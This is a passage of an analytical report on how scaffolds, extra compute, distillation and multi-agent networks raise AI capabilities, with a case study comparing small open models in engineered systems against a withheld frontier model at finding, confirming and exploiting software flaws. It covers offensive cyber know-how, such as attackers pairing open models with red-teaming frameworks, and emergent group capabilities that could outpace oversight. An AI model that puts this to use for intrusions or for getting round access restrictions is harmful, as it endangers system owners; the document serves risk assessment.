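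METR's more recent comparison (METR, 2026) avoids that benchmark and measures time horizons, or task lengths in expert working time, much as the AI Security Institute does for security tasks. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and compared them with its own general-purpose scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat a very simple loop 50.7% of the time, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat METR's scaffold only 14.5% of the time.

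METR acknowledges that the products are designed for a person to check in, and no person did. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user. The simple loop also gave the model tools and let it see the results of its actions, so METR found that elaborate scaffolds added little to a decent basic one. A basic scaffold could still add a great deal to a bare model.

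A scaffold can also lower the cost of reaching a given accuracy. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the scores and costs of 18 models on several benchmarks. In the strongest cases, moving from a general scaffold to a specialized one made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that prices for a fixed level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so the switch was worth roughly two years of progress. The specialized scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to do as well elsewhere, and nearly all the comparisons use the same general scaffold as the baseline. But a hundredfold saving would also help attackers, who could make 100 times as many attempts on a fixed budget.

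### Whether new models absorb old scaffolds

Many developers believe that each new model can do on its own what earlier models needed scaffolds to do. If so, an integrator's advantage is temporary, and testing the newest models in simple scaffolds will soon reveal most of what anyone could build from them. The best precedent is chain of thought, which users had to ask for in 2022 and which reasoning models now do on their own.

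*Training with Harnesses* (2026) gives direct evidence of how absorption can happen. It describes training a model on the outputs it produces inside a scaffold, or "harness", and reports that the trained model then did as well or better without the scaffold. On a legal test, the model had learned to recall possible charges and compare them. Putting the old scaffold back interfered, because it retrieved similar cases that often pointed to an obvious but wrong charge. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) found something similar in modular arithmetic, where a model trained to reason at greater length matched and eventually beat a model that reasoned briefly with the help of a search program and a verifier.

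Benchmark scores support the pattern less than they first appear to. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives software-engineering scores that range from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, taken together. However, the older group includes weak scaffolds that are missing from the newer one. SWE-agent with added tools, a scaffold that appears in both, was 4.6 points behind the best scaffold in the older group and 4.4 points behind in the newer one, so the gap hardly changed on the closest comparison available.

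Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the claim more directly, after preregistering the prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as browsing and reading files. The prediction roughly held on the easier questions, where the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Anthropic model, by 23 points and the scores of the three flagship models by 4 to 13. It failed on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 gained 14 points from the best scaffold, or 28 after Starace removed runs affected by a software bug, while GPT-5.5 gained only 6.

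Some of the 28-point gap may come from the tools, because the scaffold that did worst with Opus 4.7 had a web browser where the other two had a search tool. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off to save money. Reasoning is the main thing newer models are supposed to have absorbed, so the results are weaker evidence about models as people actually use them.

A poor match between model and scaffold can reduce performance even more. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published scientific results from the original code. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 solved 37 of 39 tasks in the Codex scaffold but only 20 in another called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent, so there was nothing generally wrong with that scaffold. GPT-5.4 read answers off pictures of graphs in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared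 with 1% in Codex, and this often failed when it had given up on running the original code. A safety tester who used only CORE-Agent would have missed nearly half of the tasks GPT-5.4 could solve.

*ReCreate* (2026) reports that one fixed model solved 184 software problems with at least one of five scaffolds, but only 147 with the best single scaffold. Part of the difference is probably luck, since five attempts with the same scaffold would also solve more problems than one attempt.

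Strong models may need different help from weak ones. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) notes that scaffold improvements often help weaker models more. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) reports the same for short problems but the opposite for long tasks that span a whole software project, where help with tracking progress and checking results let strong models finish work they could not finish alone.

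There is stronger evidence that training can replace the procedures a scaffold supplies than that it can replace the access a scaffold provides. Planning, checking and backtracking happen in text that the model writes, so training can teach them. Training cannot put tomorrow's web pages, a private database or a laboratory robot into the weights. When tasks are long, even external procedures can remain useful through several generations of models. A strong model may also take over the integrator's work without making scaffolds unnecessary. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses* describes a frontier model that starts with a minimal scaffold and rewrites the software that runs it.

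### Spending more compute on each answer

Some gains that seem to come from a better scaffold may come from extra computation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general agent with one whose scaffold the author had designed for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games. GPT-5.6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, did better with the specialized scaffold, even though that scaffold gave it no extra rules or solutions. Having a script restart lost games, instead of leaving that to the model, closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap between the two agents. Instructing the general agent to stop and report difficulties raised its average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points. These improvements also used more tokens, and Rodionov could not separate the effect of better organization from that of extra computation.

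Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. A developer or user can increase it by letting the model reason longer, having it revise its work, or sampling many answers. Repeated attempts can make up for low reliability, as they can for an attacker. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

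The correct answer still has to be identified among the 100. Picking at random succeeds only 2% of the time, and a majority vote fails if some wrong answer is more common than the right one. Repeated sampling therefore helps most when answers are easy to check, as with a program that can be run against tests. It helps much less with a biology protocol that takes weeks to try in a laboratory.

AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, shows how far extra compute at run time can substitute for training compute. Davidson and colleagues compared a version with about 300 million parameters, which wrote a million candidate programs per problem, with a version with 9 billion parameters, which wrote 1,000. The small model solved more problems, although the large one had used about 100 times as much training compute. Each attempt by the small model took roughly one-thirtieth as much compute, so its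 million attempts needed only about 33 times as much compute as the large model's thousand, assuming programs of similar length.

Multiplying the cost of every answer is expensive for a company with millions of users, but for someone who needs to solve one problem once, it may be trivial compared with the cost of training a better model. A larger budget doesn't always help, because an agent that has settled on a bad plan can use the extra tokens to keep pursuing it. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, its time horizon barely changed.

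### Training small models on the outputs of large ones

Extra inference-time compute must be used again for every answer. Distillation makes an improvement permanent by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Training the student requires the teacher's text but not its weights, so a model whose weights stay on its developer's servers can still serve as a teacher.

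Davidson and colleagues use Orca as their example. Its makers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a large collection of questions and explain the answers in detail, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on about 6 million of those answers. The fine-tuning took about 2.5% as much compute as the model's earlier training. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, and Davidson and colleagues convert that result to a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. The estimate could be anywhere from 4 to 24 under their assumptions, because OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-3.5.

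That calculation includes only the student's training. The teacher's training cost far more, but someone else had already paid for it. Distillation therefore spreads existing abilities cheaply, but it doesn't advance the frontier because, as Davidson and colleagues note, it requires a better model to learn from. The student may also improve only on the kinds of task its training examples cover, although Orca seemed fairly general.

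Checking the larger model's solutions before training a small model on them helps a great deal. In another experiment described by Davidson and colleagues, a small model solved 7.5% of a set of programming problems before training on a larger model's solutions and 21.5% afterwards. When the researchers first ran the solutions and kept only those that worked, the small model solved 38.2%. So distillation, like repeated sampling, works best where a computer can check the answers.

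The teacher can also be a whole system. In *Training with Harnesses*, the teacher was the same model working inside a scaffold, and the student kept the benefit after the scaffold was removed. Training can therefore put an ability that someone first assembled from several parts into a single set of weights. If those weights are open, anyone who downloads them gets the ability without rebuilding the system that produced it.

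## A test case: one frontier model against systems built from small open models

A skilled integrator can get a lot out of modest models, at least on ordinary tasks. In April 2026, a dispute over finding software flaws raised the possibility that the same might be true of a dangerous capability. If small open models in a well-built system can do what Claude Mythos Preview does, withholding Mythos Preview protects people much less than it seems to.

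AISLE, the start-up that began the dispute, sells a system for finding and repairing flaws, so it gains if customers decide that the system matters more than the model. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued that it does in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within two days of Anthropic's announcement. He pointed out that Anthropic had also used a system, which ranked files by how promising they looked and used crashes to confirm that flaws were real. The disagreement is therefore about how much a better model adds, and the answer differs between the stages of the work: search (deciding which code to examine), detection (recognizing a flaw in that code), verification (showing that the flaw is real) and exploitation (turning it into a working attack).

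### Recognizing a flaw in isolated code

Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. Fort extracted the function that contained it, told eight small or cheap models where the function's input came from, and asked each model once, without tools, to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

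A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave the full explanation, although the prompt hinted at the kind of arithmetic involved. Kimi K2 gave part of it. Qwen3 32B had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

A reader later gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored perfectly on the flawed code, so the original eight out of eight is weak evidence of skill.

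False alarms on this scale would overwhelm anyone who used the models alone. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw and a model wrongly flags two-thirds of the others. A reviewer would receive about 666 false alarms for every real flaw. The rate is probably lower on ordinary code than on freshly repaired functions, which closely resemble flawed ones, but even a much lower rate would be a burden.

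Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that isolating the function had removed the hardest part of the search. Fort had acknowledged this limit, writing that these were "not end-to-end autonomous repo-scale discovery tests". He answered that a good system narrows the search beforehand and removes false alarms afterwards. That design is reasonable, but the first test included neither step.

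### Searching a whole codebase

Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a program of about 1,700 lines that treats every file the same way. It first asks a model to describe the file and identify where outside data enters it. In a second call, the model looks for flaws. Over several further rounds, the model challenges each finding and can search the rest of the code for supporting evidence. The program doesn't try to guess which files are likely to contain flaws, because cheap models can read all of them.

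Fort first gave six models the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18. Three of the six models were new, so the totals can't be compared directly with those from the earlier test, but GPT-OSS-20b was in both tests. Inside nano-analyzer, its false alarms fell from three in three runs to none, while its detections fell from three to two. The weights were identical, so this is decent evidence for Fort's thesis, although three runs is very few and the test on the repaired file counted only false reports of that one flaw.

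He then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, with about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. He used gpt-5.4-nano, which was OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model but was not open-weight. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of findings. People working with coding assistants examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix. Another was in networking code about 26 years old, and its severity had not yet been decided. All the scans and benchmarks together cost less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time.

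The cheap scanner, nano-analyzer, reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort also reports no success with the subtle OpenBSD flaw. Brute force can replace clever searching when a flaw is visible within one file and looks like something the prompts describe, but it works less well when the flaw depends on more complicated logic.

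In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent security blogger clearbluejar, who sells a course on this kind of work, repeated the experiment with two open-weight models small enough for a single graphics card. Many of the tests ran on hosted copies of the models. clearbluejar ran nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the flawed one, and both models appeared to miss the flaw. Gemma 4 31B described a safety check that the code did not contain. GPT-OSS-20b got the right answer in one of three review rounds, and the program discarded the finding because it lacked a majority.

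Repeating the runs changed the results. Gemma found the flaw in the next 17 scans of that file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived in 11 of 14 further reviews. A single run can therefore badly understate what a small model can do, but every extra scan produces more false alarms.

False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemma's first scan produced 30 findings, and when clearbluejar checked them by hand, only one was a real defect, unrelated to the flaw Mythos Preview had found. An added stage, in which the same model had to show that an attacker could reach the faulty code, cut Gemma's list to five and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to four. The known flaw passed this filter in all five attempts, but clearbluejar had to feed it in separately because it was not among the original 30 findings. The experiment therefore shows that the stages can work, but not that they did so in one uninterrupted run.

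### Proving that a flaw is real

The most convincing way to rule out a false alarm is to trigger the flaw in a running program. Security researcher Niels Provos built a workflow around this principle and described it on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. One agent reads an ongoing journal of the investigation and decides which specialized agent to use next. The specialized agents guess at possible flaws and write small programs to test those guesses.

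Provos began with the OpenBSD flaw, which he knew well because he had added the faulty code in 1998. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but did not prove it. Provos then guided Claude Opus 4.6 by hand until it could crash the system reliably. That was a weak test of independent discovery, but he used what he learned to improve the workflow.

In a later, more informative run, Provos replaced the Anthropic model with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and changed nothing else. The system found a previously unreported 18-year-old flaw in another widely used library and produced a test that confirmed it. GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens per investigation, versus roughly 10 million for Anthropic's models, but its lower price kept the cost close to Sonnet's $30.

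Stronger models still helped. Provos used Claude Opus 4.7, again with his own guidance, to work out how serious the flaw was, and a smaller Qwen model he tried could not run the workflow. GLM 5.1 ran on Z.AI's servers throughout, so an open-weight model could do the work, but not one that fits on an ordinary workstation.

At this stage, small models have less trouble understanding a flaw than triggering it. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran twelve configurations of Qwen models, each on a single graphics card. The models received descriptions of ten known flaws from the CyberGym benchmark and had to produce inputs that triggered them. In almost every run that the researchers examined, including the failures, the model named the right function and explained the flaw correctly. The models produced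 a working input in 85.2% of runs on the six easier tasks, two of which an empty file would have solved, and in 18.8% of runs on the four harder ones.

In one run, a model had the right diagnosis but submitted 243 different files with the same formatting mistake. A simple format checker in the scaffold might have caught it. Better models also helped. With the same scaffold, the success rate on the four harder tasks rose from 7% for Qwen 3.5 to 33% for Qwen 3.6 and 50% for Qwen 3.8. The Qwen 3.5 figure includes some smaller models, but the one size that all three generations share also improved.

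### Turning a flaw into an attack

Fort's evidence is weakest on exploitation. He asked models to describe how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw. Several gave plausible answers, but none found Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest step, and he did not test the alternatives they proposed. He concedes that exploitation may depend more on frontier models. He argues that defenders need it less often than discovery and repair, but attackers are unlikely to share that priority.

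The *ExploitGym* benchmark (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures this stage directly. Each model received a flaw and an input that triggered it, so it did not have to search for or detect the flaw. To succeed, the model had to produce a working attack through the intended flaw within two hours. The researchers later repeated the successful tasks with standard defenses switched on.

| Model | Successes out of 898 | In the Linux kernel | Successes with defenses on |
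|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

GLM-5.1, which had driven discovery from start to finish in Provos's workflow, exploited four of 898 flaws, and none once the defenses were on. It refused 23 tasks, far too few to explain the gap. The same open model could therefore help find and confirm a new flaw but could almost never turn a known one into an attack.

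Pooling weaker models did not close the gap. Together, the five models below the top two exploited 61 flaws, including only four that neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 exploited. More time didn't help Claude Opus 4.6 either, as it stopped making progress about 30 minutes into a six-hour limit, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well past the second hour.

However, ExploitGym tests models in general-purpose coding agents. Wang and colleagues supplied no specialized tools for exploitation and allowed one attempt per task. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they classified a flaw as impossible to exploit, and a scaffold that prompted them to continue might partly correct this. Nobody in this dispute built a specialized exploitation system around open models and ran it on the same tasks, which would settle the matter. Until someone does, the safest reading is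 that exploitation needed a frontier model in mid-2026, and that a much better system might have reduced that need by an unknown amount.

GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly as often as Mythos Preview, 210 times to 226, if we count cases where the agent broke in through a different flaw from the one it had received. The term "frontier model" therefore doesn't refer only to Mythos Preview here.

More recent tests also suggest that the choice of model matters. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network in which it had planted no flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, at a median cost of $168. The network had no defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Still, if the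 institute used similar scaffolds for all three, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with either Astra model was enough to raise the success rate from zero to 100% of finished runs. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so the boundary between what they can do and what only frontier models can do is likely to move.

### What attackers have assembled

Attackers are already building systems of this kind. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combine automated frameworks built for red teaming (attacking an organization, with its permission, to test its defenses) with either cheap open models or access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC doesn't separate the two, so its findings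 can't show how much of the rise is due to open models.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that dozens of groups now delegate decisions to AI agents, and that good scaffolds make even older open models such as DeepSeek's effective. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent little more than the target's name and a request for a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

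These attacks did not involve the abilities that set Mythos Preview apart. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC found no new weaknesses in them, and that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already obtain. The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also noisier and therefore easier to detect for now. The NCSC believes ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

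An attacker who targets old, unpatched flaws can often skip the stage at which open models did worst in ExploitGym, because someone else has already published a working attack. The attacker then only has to search many targets for a known weakness and apply a tool that fits. Systems built from cheap components can do this today, and restricting access to a frontier model does not prevent it.

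## What groups of agents can do that single agents cannot

The people who built these hacking systems chose the parts and how to connect them. Agents that can contact each other may do some of this themselves. The idea that many limited parts might together become very capable predates today's agents, and agents play only a minor role in its best-known version.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Researchers studying superintelligence usually imagined a single agent pursuing its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services instead. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for a task within limits on time and resources. A translation service finishes when it has translated the document, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal has no natural stopping point.

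Drexler starts from the observation that AI can increasingly automate the tasks involved in developing AI. Each automated task helps developers build better tools, which help automate further tasks. This improvement takes place across many tools and the people who use them, so no single system has to rewrite itself. Developing new services can itself be a service, so the system can build one for a task that no existing service can handle. The collection can therefore be general even if each service is narrow. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in his term "comprehensive AI services" has the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this model, agents are products that are useful for some jobs but not needed for progress.

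Drexler warned that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and he called for more research on how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that services might be easier to control than a single agent but still worried about malicious users. He also noted that some researchers were still concerned about agentic superintelligence. Shah (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, explained that in Drexler's model, AI surpasses human abilities before any single general agent exists. People would then have powerful tools by the time they had to control such an agent, but rules introduced only after one appeared would come late.

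Later developments have weakened one part of Drexler's model. He used translation as his example of a service, but in the same year GPT-2 began to translate as a by-product of general training. One large training run turned out to be a good way to get many narrow skills at once. This doesn't refute his broader claim that a system can be general even if no part of it is, because a broad model can also serve as a component.

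### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that this level of ability may first appear in a network of communicating agents, none of which has it alone. The agents might work together like employees of a company, or trade with each other and coordinate partly through prices.

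Their example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and Agent A writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone, so the group has an assembled capability. This version is ordinary engineering because someone had to set up Agent A, but the hypothesis is more unsettling when agents find their own partners.

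For that to happen, agents must be good at different things, which may result from differences in their training, tools or scaffolds. Specialists must also be cheap enough that businesses prefer them to using one expensive model for every task. Agents then need a way to find and use each other's skills. Tomašev and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents exchange messages and tasks. Once such a network exists, a better orchestrator could suddenly make the whole network more capable by dividing tasks more sensibly, even if no individual agent had improved. The network may not need a central orchestrator, since agents could borrow or buy skills directly from each other.

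Tomašev and colleagues expect the growth of agent networks to depend on costs as well as technology. A network will stay sparse if companies find agents expensive to integrate, but it could grow faster than the means of overseeing it if standards remove most of that expense. The paper concentrates on AGI that arises unplanned, and proposes controlled markets and other protections for that case. It sets aside AGI deliberately built from modules, because the developer could include safeguards.

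### When dividing the work helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the financial example. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six tests, using 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent groups, agents worked without contact, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized groups, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In decentralized groups, agents debated until they reached a consensus. Hybrid groups had both an orchestrator and direct contact between agents. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools, and roughly the same reasoning budget.

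The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so +81% on the financial test means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks.

| Test | Kind of task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralized, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9% | Independent, −35% |
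| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralized, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

Across all the tests, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but they did better on some tests and worse on others. On the financial test, one agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less material. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralized group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check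 an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up part of the group's budget.

In the main comparison, the agents in each group ran on the same model. The financial gain came from dividing the work, not from combining different skills, so it supports only part of the patchwork argument. The token budgets may not have been quite equal. Kim and colleagues report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralized groups, which would be odd if both had used the same number of tokens. If the groups used more, the experiment overstates their gains and understates their losses.

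Kim and colleagues also propose as a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In their regression, the benefit of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the average. This reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% interval for the 0.040 term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the estimate of the 45% threshold is very imprecise. On Terminal-Bench, single agents succeeded well below 45% of the time, and centralized groups still did much worse than they did.

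Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Groups did worse than single agents in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and setting, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, they trailed by 28 percentage points on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, they trailed by 13 and 22 points. But the design seriously handicapped the groups. The agent that planned the work never saw the tool descriptions, and the agent that used the tools followed exactly only about a quarter of the planner's orders to change records. Better-designed groups would probably trail by less.

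### More agents or more attempts

Five agents get at least five attempts at a question, so they should often beat a single attempt even if they never communicate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies, covering 516 multi-agent configurations, to see how much of the reported benefit remains under a fairer comparison. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten one attempt by a single agent. The advantage disappeared in 53 of them when the single agent could also answer several times and take a majority vote.

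In one of the audited studies, a single attempt scored 67.0% on average across 14 pairings of a model with a test, and five agents that debated scored 71.5%. A majority vote among the same five agents' first answers, before any discussion, scored 74.7%. Debate therefore beat a single attempt by 4.5 points but did about 3 points worse than the vote.

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found that automatically designed groups consistently did worse than voting while costing up to ten times as much. But *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat voting by 1.3 points at comparable compute on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and that a method in which models read and combine each other's answers beat voting by 2.7 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment put debate 1.5 points behind voting on the same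 test. Either way, the effect is small when every agent reads the same question.

Let *Y* be the right answer, *X*ₛ the evidence every agent shares, and *X*₁ to *X*ₖ the evidence each agent holds privately. If the private evidence reveals nothing about *Y* beyond what the shared evidence does, or *I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *X*ₛ) = 0, where *I* measures information, then no conversation between the agents can add any information about *Y*. Talking may still help them use the evidence they have, because it gives them more computation, but so would thinking for longer or voting.

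When agents each hold different evidence, they can together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Suppose three agents each see one of three coin tosses and must decide whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two tosses give no clue to the answer, but all three settle it. The agents must still communicate what they know and use it properly, and they may fail. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to a four-choice problem among debating copies of an open-weight model, the copies did worse than random guessing.

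Discussion can also spread errors. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents starts out right, the expected change in that share is (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, which is negative when *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, this threshold is 75%, so a group that starts at 50% rises to 60% after one round, while a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. The model is simplified, since real agents are more likely to change their answers when most others disagree, but it gives a plausible reason why stronger agents gain less from discussion.

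The proof about shared evidence applies only to closed problems, in which agents receive no feedback from outside. Agents that read different web pages or try different actions soon have different evidence, even if they are copies of one model. A group therefore has much more potential to outperform a single agent when its members explore than when they debate an exam question.

### Testing the patchwork premises

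Models' skills are uneven. In *SciOrch* (2026), four models each had the best score, or tied for it, in at least one of nine scientific disciplines. One of them, GPT-4o, led in physics despite being an older model, so some of the differences may be chance. A model can also be the best at one part of a question, such as reading the figure, without being the best on the whole question. But a group whose members have different strengths may not be able to use them. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed groups on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralized groups did 12.6 points worse on average than groups made up only of the stronger model, and decentralized groups did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger member.

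The evidence on cost is also mixed. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes an orchestrator that learned to divide work between a cheap, weak model and an expensive, strong one. Over training, the cheap model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Using cheaper models selectively can therefore save money, but this does not show that businesses will keep a large population of specialists, because both models were generalists. Messages between agents also cost money, which can cancel the saving.

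MoltBook is a social network where more than two million AI agents can read and answer each other's posts. The network offers a large natural test of whether connecting agents is enough for a group to outperform a single agent. For *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted 2,158 very hard exam questions there. Of these posts, 98.4% received no comments, and the discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model commonly used to run these agents, got 15.7% right by itself. On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussions scored 8.6%, compared with 20.0% for Claude.

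The agents also ignored much easier tasks. Li and colleagues spread the facts needed for school arithmetic problems across several comments, and 93 of 103 problems received no outside reply. Of the 12 replies that attempted an answer, 11 were correct, so the agents could combine information when they tried. When the task was just to continue a sequence of numbers, 35 of 50 posts got no reply, and only six of the 17 replies were correct. Nobody had told these agents to solve problems for strangers, so the experiment is weak evidence of what they could do with a common task. It does show that connecting two million agents does not automatically make them a capable group.

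The premise about orchestrators has better support. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, a 2026 paper, describes a group of three small models whose orchestrator improved over five rounds of training. The group's score rose from 61.1% to 82.7% on a broad knowledge test, where the best member scored 78.2% alone, and from 67.0% to 88.4% on a programming test, where the best member scored 72.4%. After the first round, the group was worse than its best member on both tests, so a poor orchestrator can waste its members' ability. The single models did not get extra attempts, which might account for some of the group's advantage over them. The group improved gradually during training, but anyone who replaced the first orchestrator with the last would see the whole improvement at once.

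The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes commercial orchestrators that Sakana AI trained to use other developers' frontier models. The faster version, Fugu, picks one model for each request, and Fugu-Ultra can assign different parts of a task to several. Sakana AI reports that on various benchmarks the orchestrators outperformed the publicly accessible models and roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, two Anthropic models left out of the pool because the public could not use them. If this holds up, an integrator may be able to match a withheld model's general ability by combining the models that remain. But Sakana AI was evaluating its own product, took the other models' scores from their developers, and still depended on frontier models to do the work. On ExploitGym, pooling the successes of five weaker models added almost nothing to those of the top two, so orchestration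 may help much less when no available model can do the hardest step.

### Noticing a collective capability

Li and colleagues write the basic test for collective intelligence as *g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *S*) > max *f*ᵢ, where *S* here stands for the structure of interaction. The group's result must beat the best result that any member achieves alone. For a patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues would want the group to do this routinely and across a wide enough range of subjects. One success would be weak evidence, since a group with many members has many chances to get lucky.

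A fair test of whether a group can do more than the best single agent should give that agent as much computation as the group. This matters for understanding where the ability came from, but less for judging the danger. If 1,000 agents working separately can break into a system because one of them gets lucky, the system's owner has much the same problem as if the agents had cooperated.

Choosing which group of agents to test is harder than scoring it. Twenty agents can form more than a million different groups of two or more, even with their tools and instructions fixed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relays a warning that specialized agents could gain a dangerous joint capability through interaction alone, although none had crossed a risk threshold. It also describes research by Riedl in which agents prompted to think about what the others might do settled into stable,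 distinct roles. Nobody had assigned these roles, so a list of the agents' official jobs would not have revealed them.

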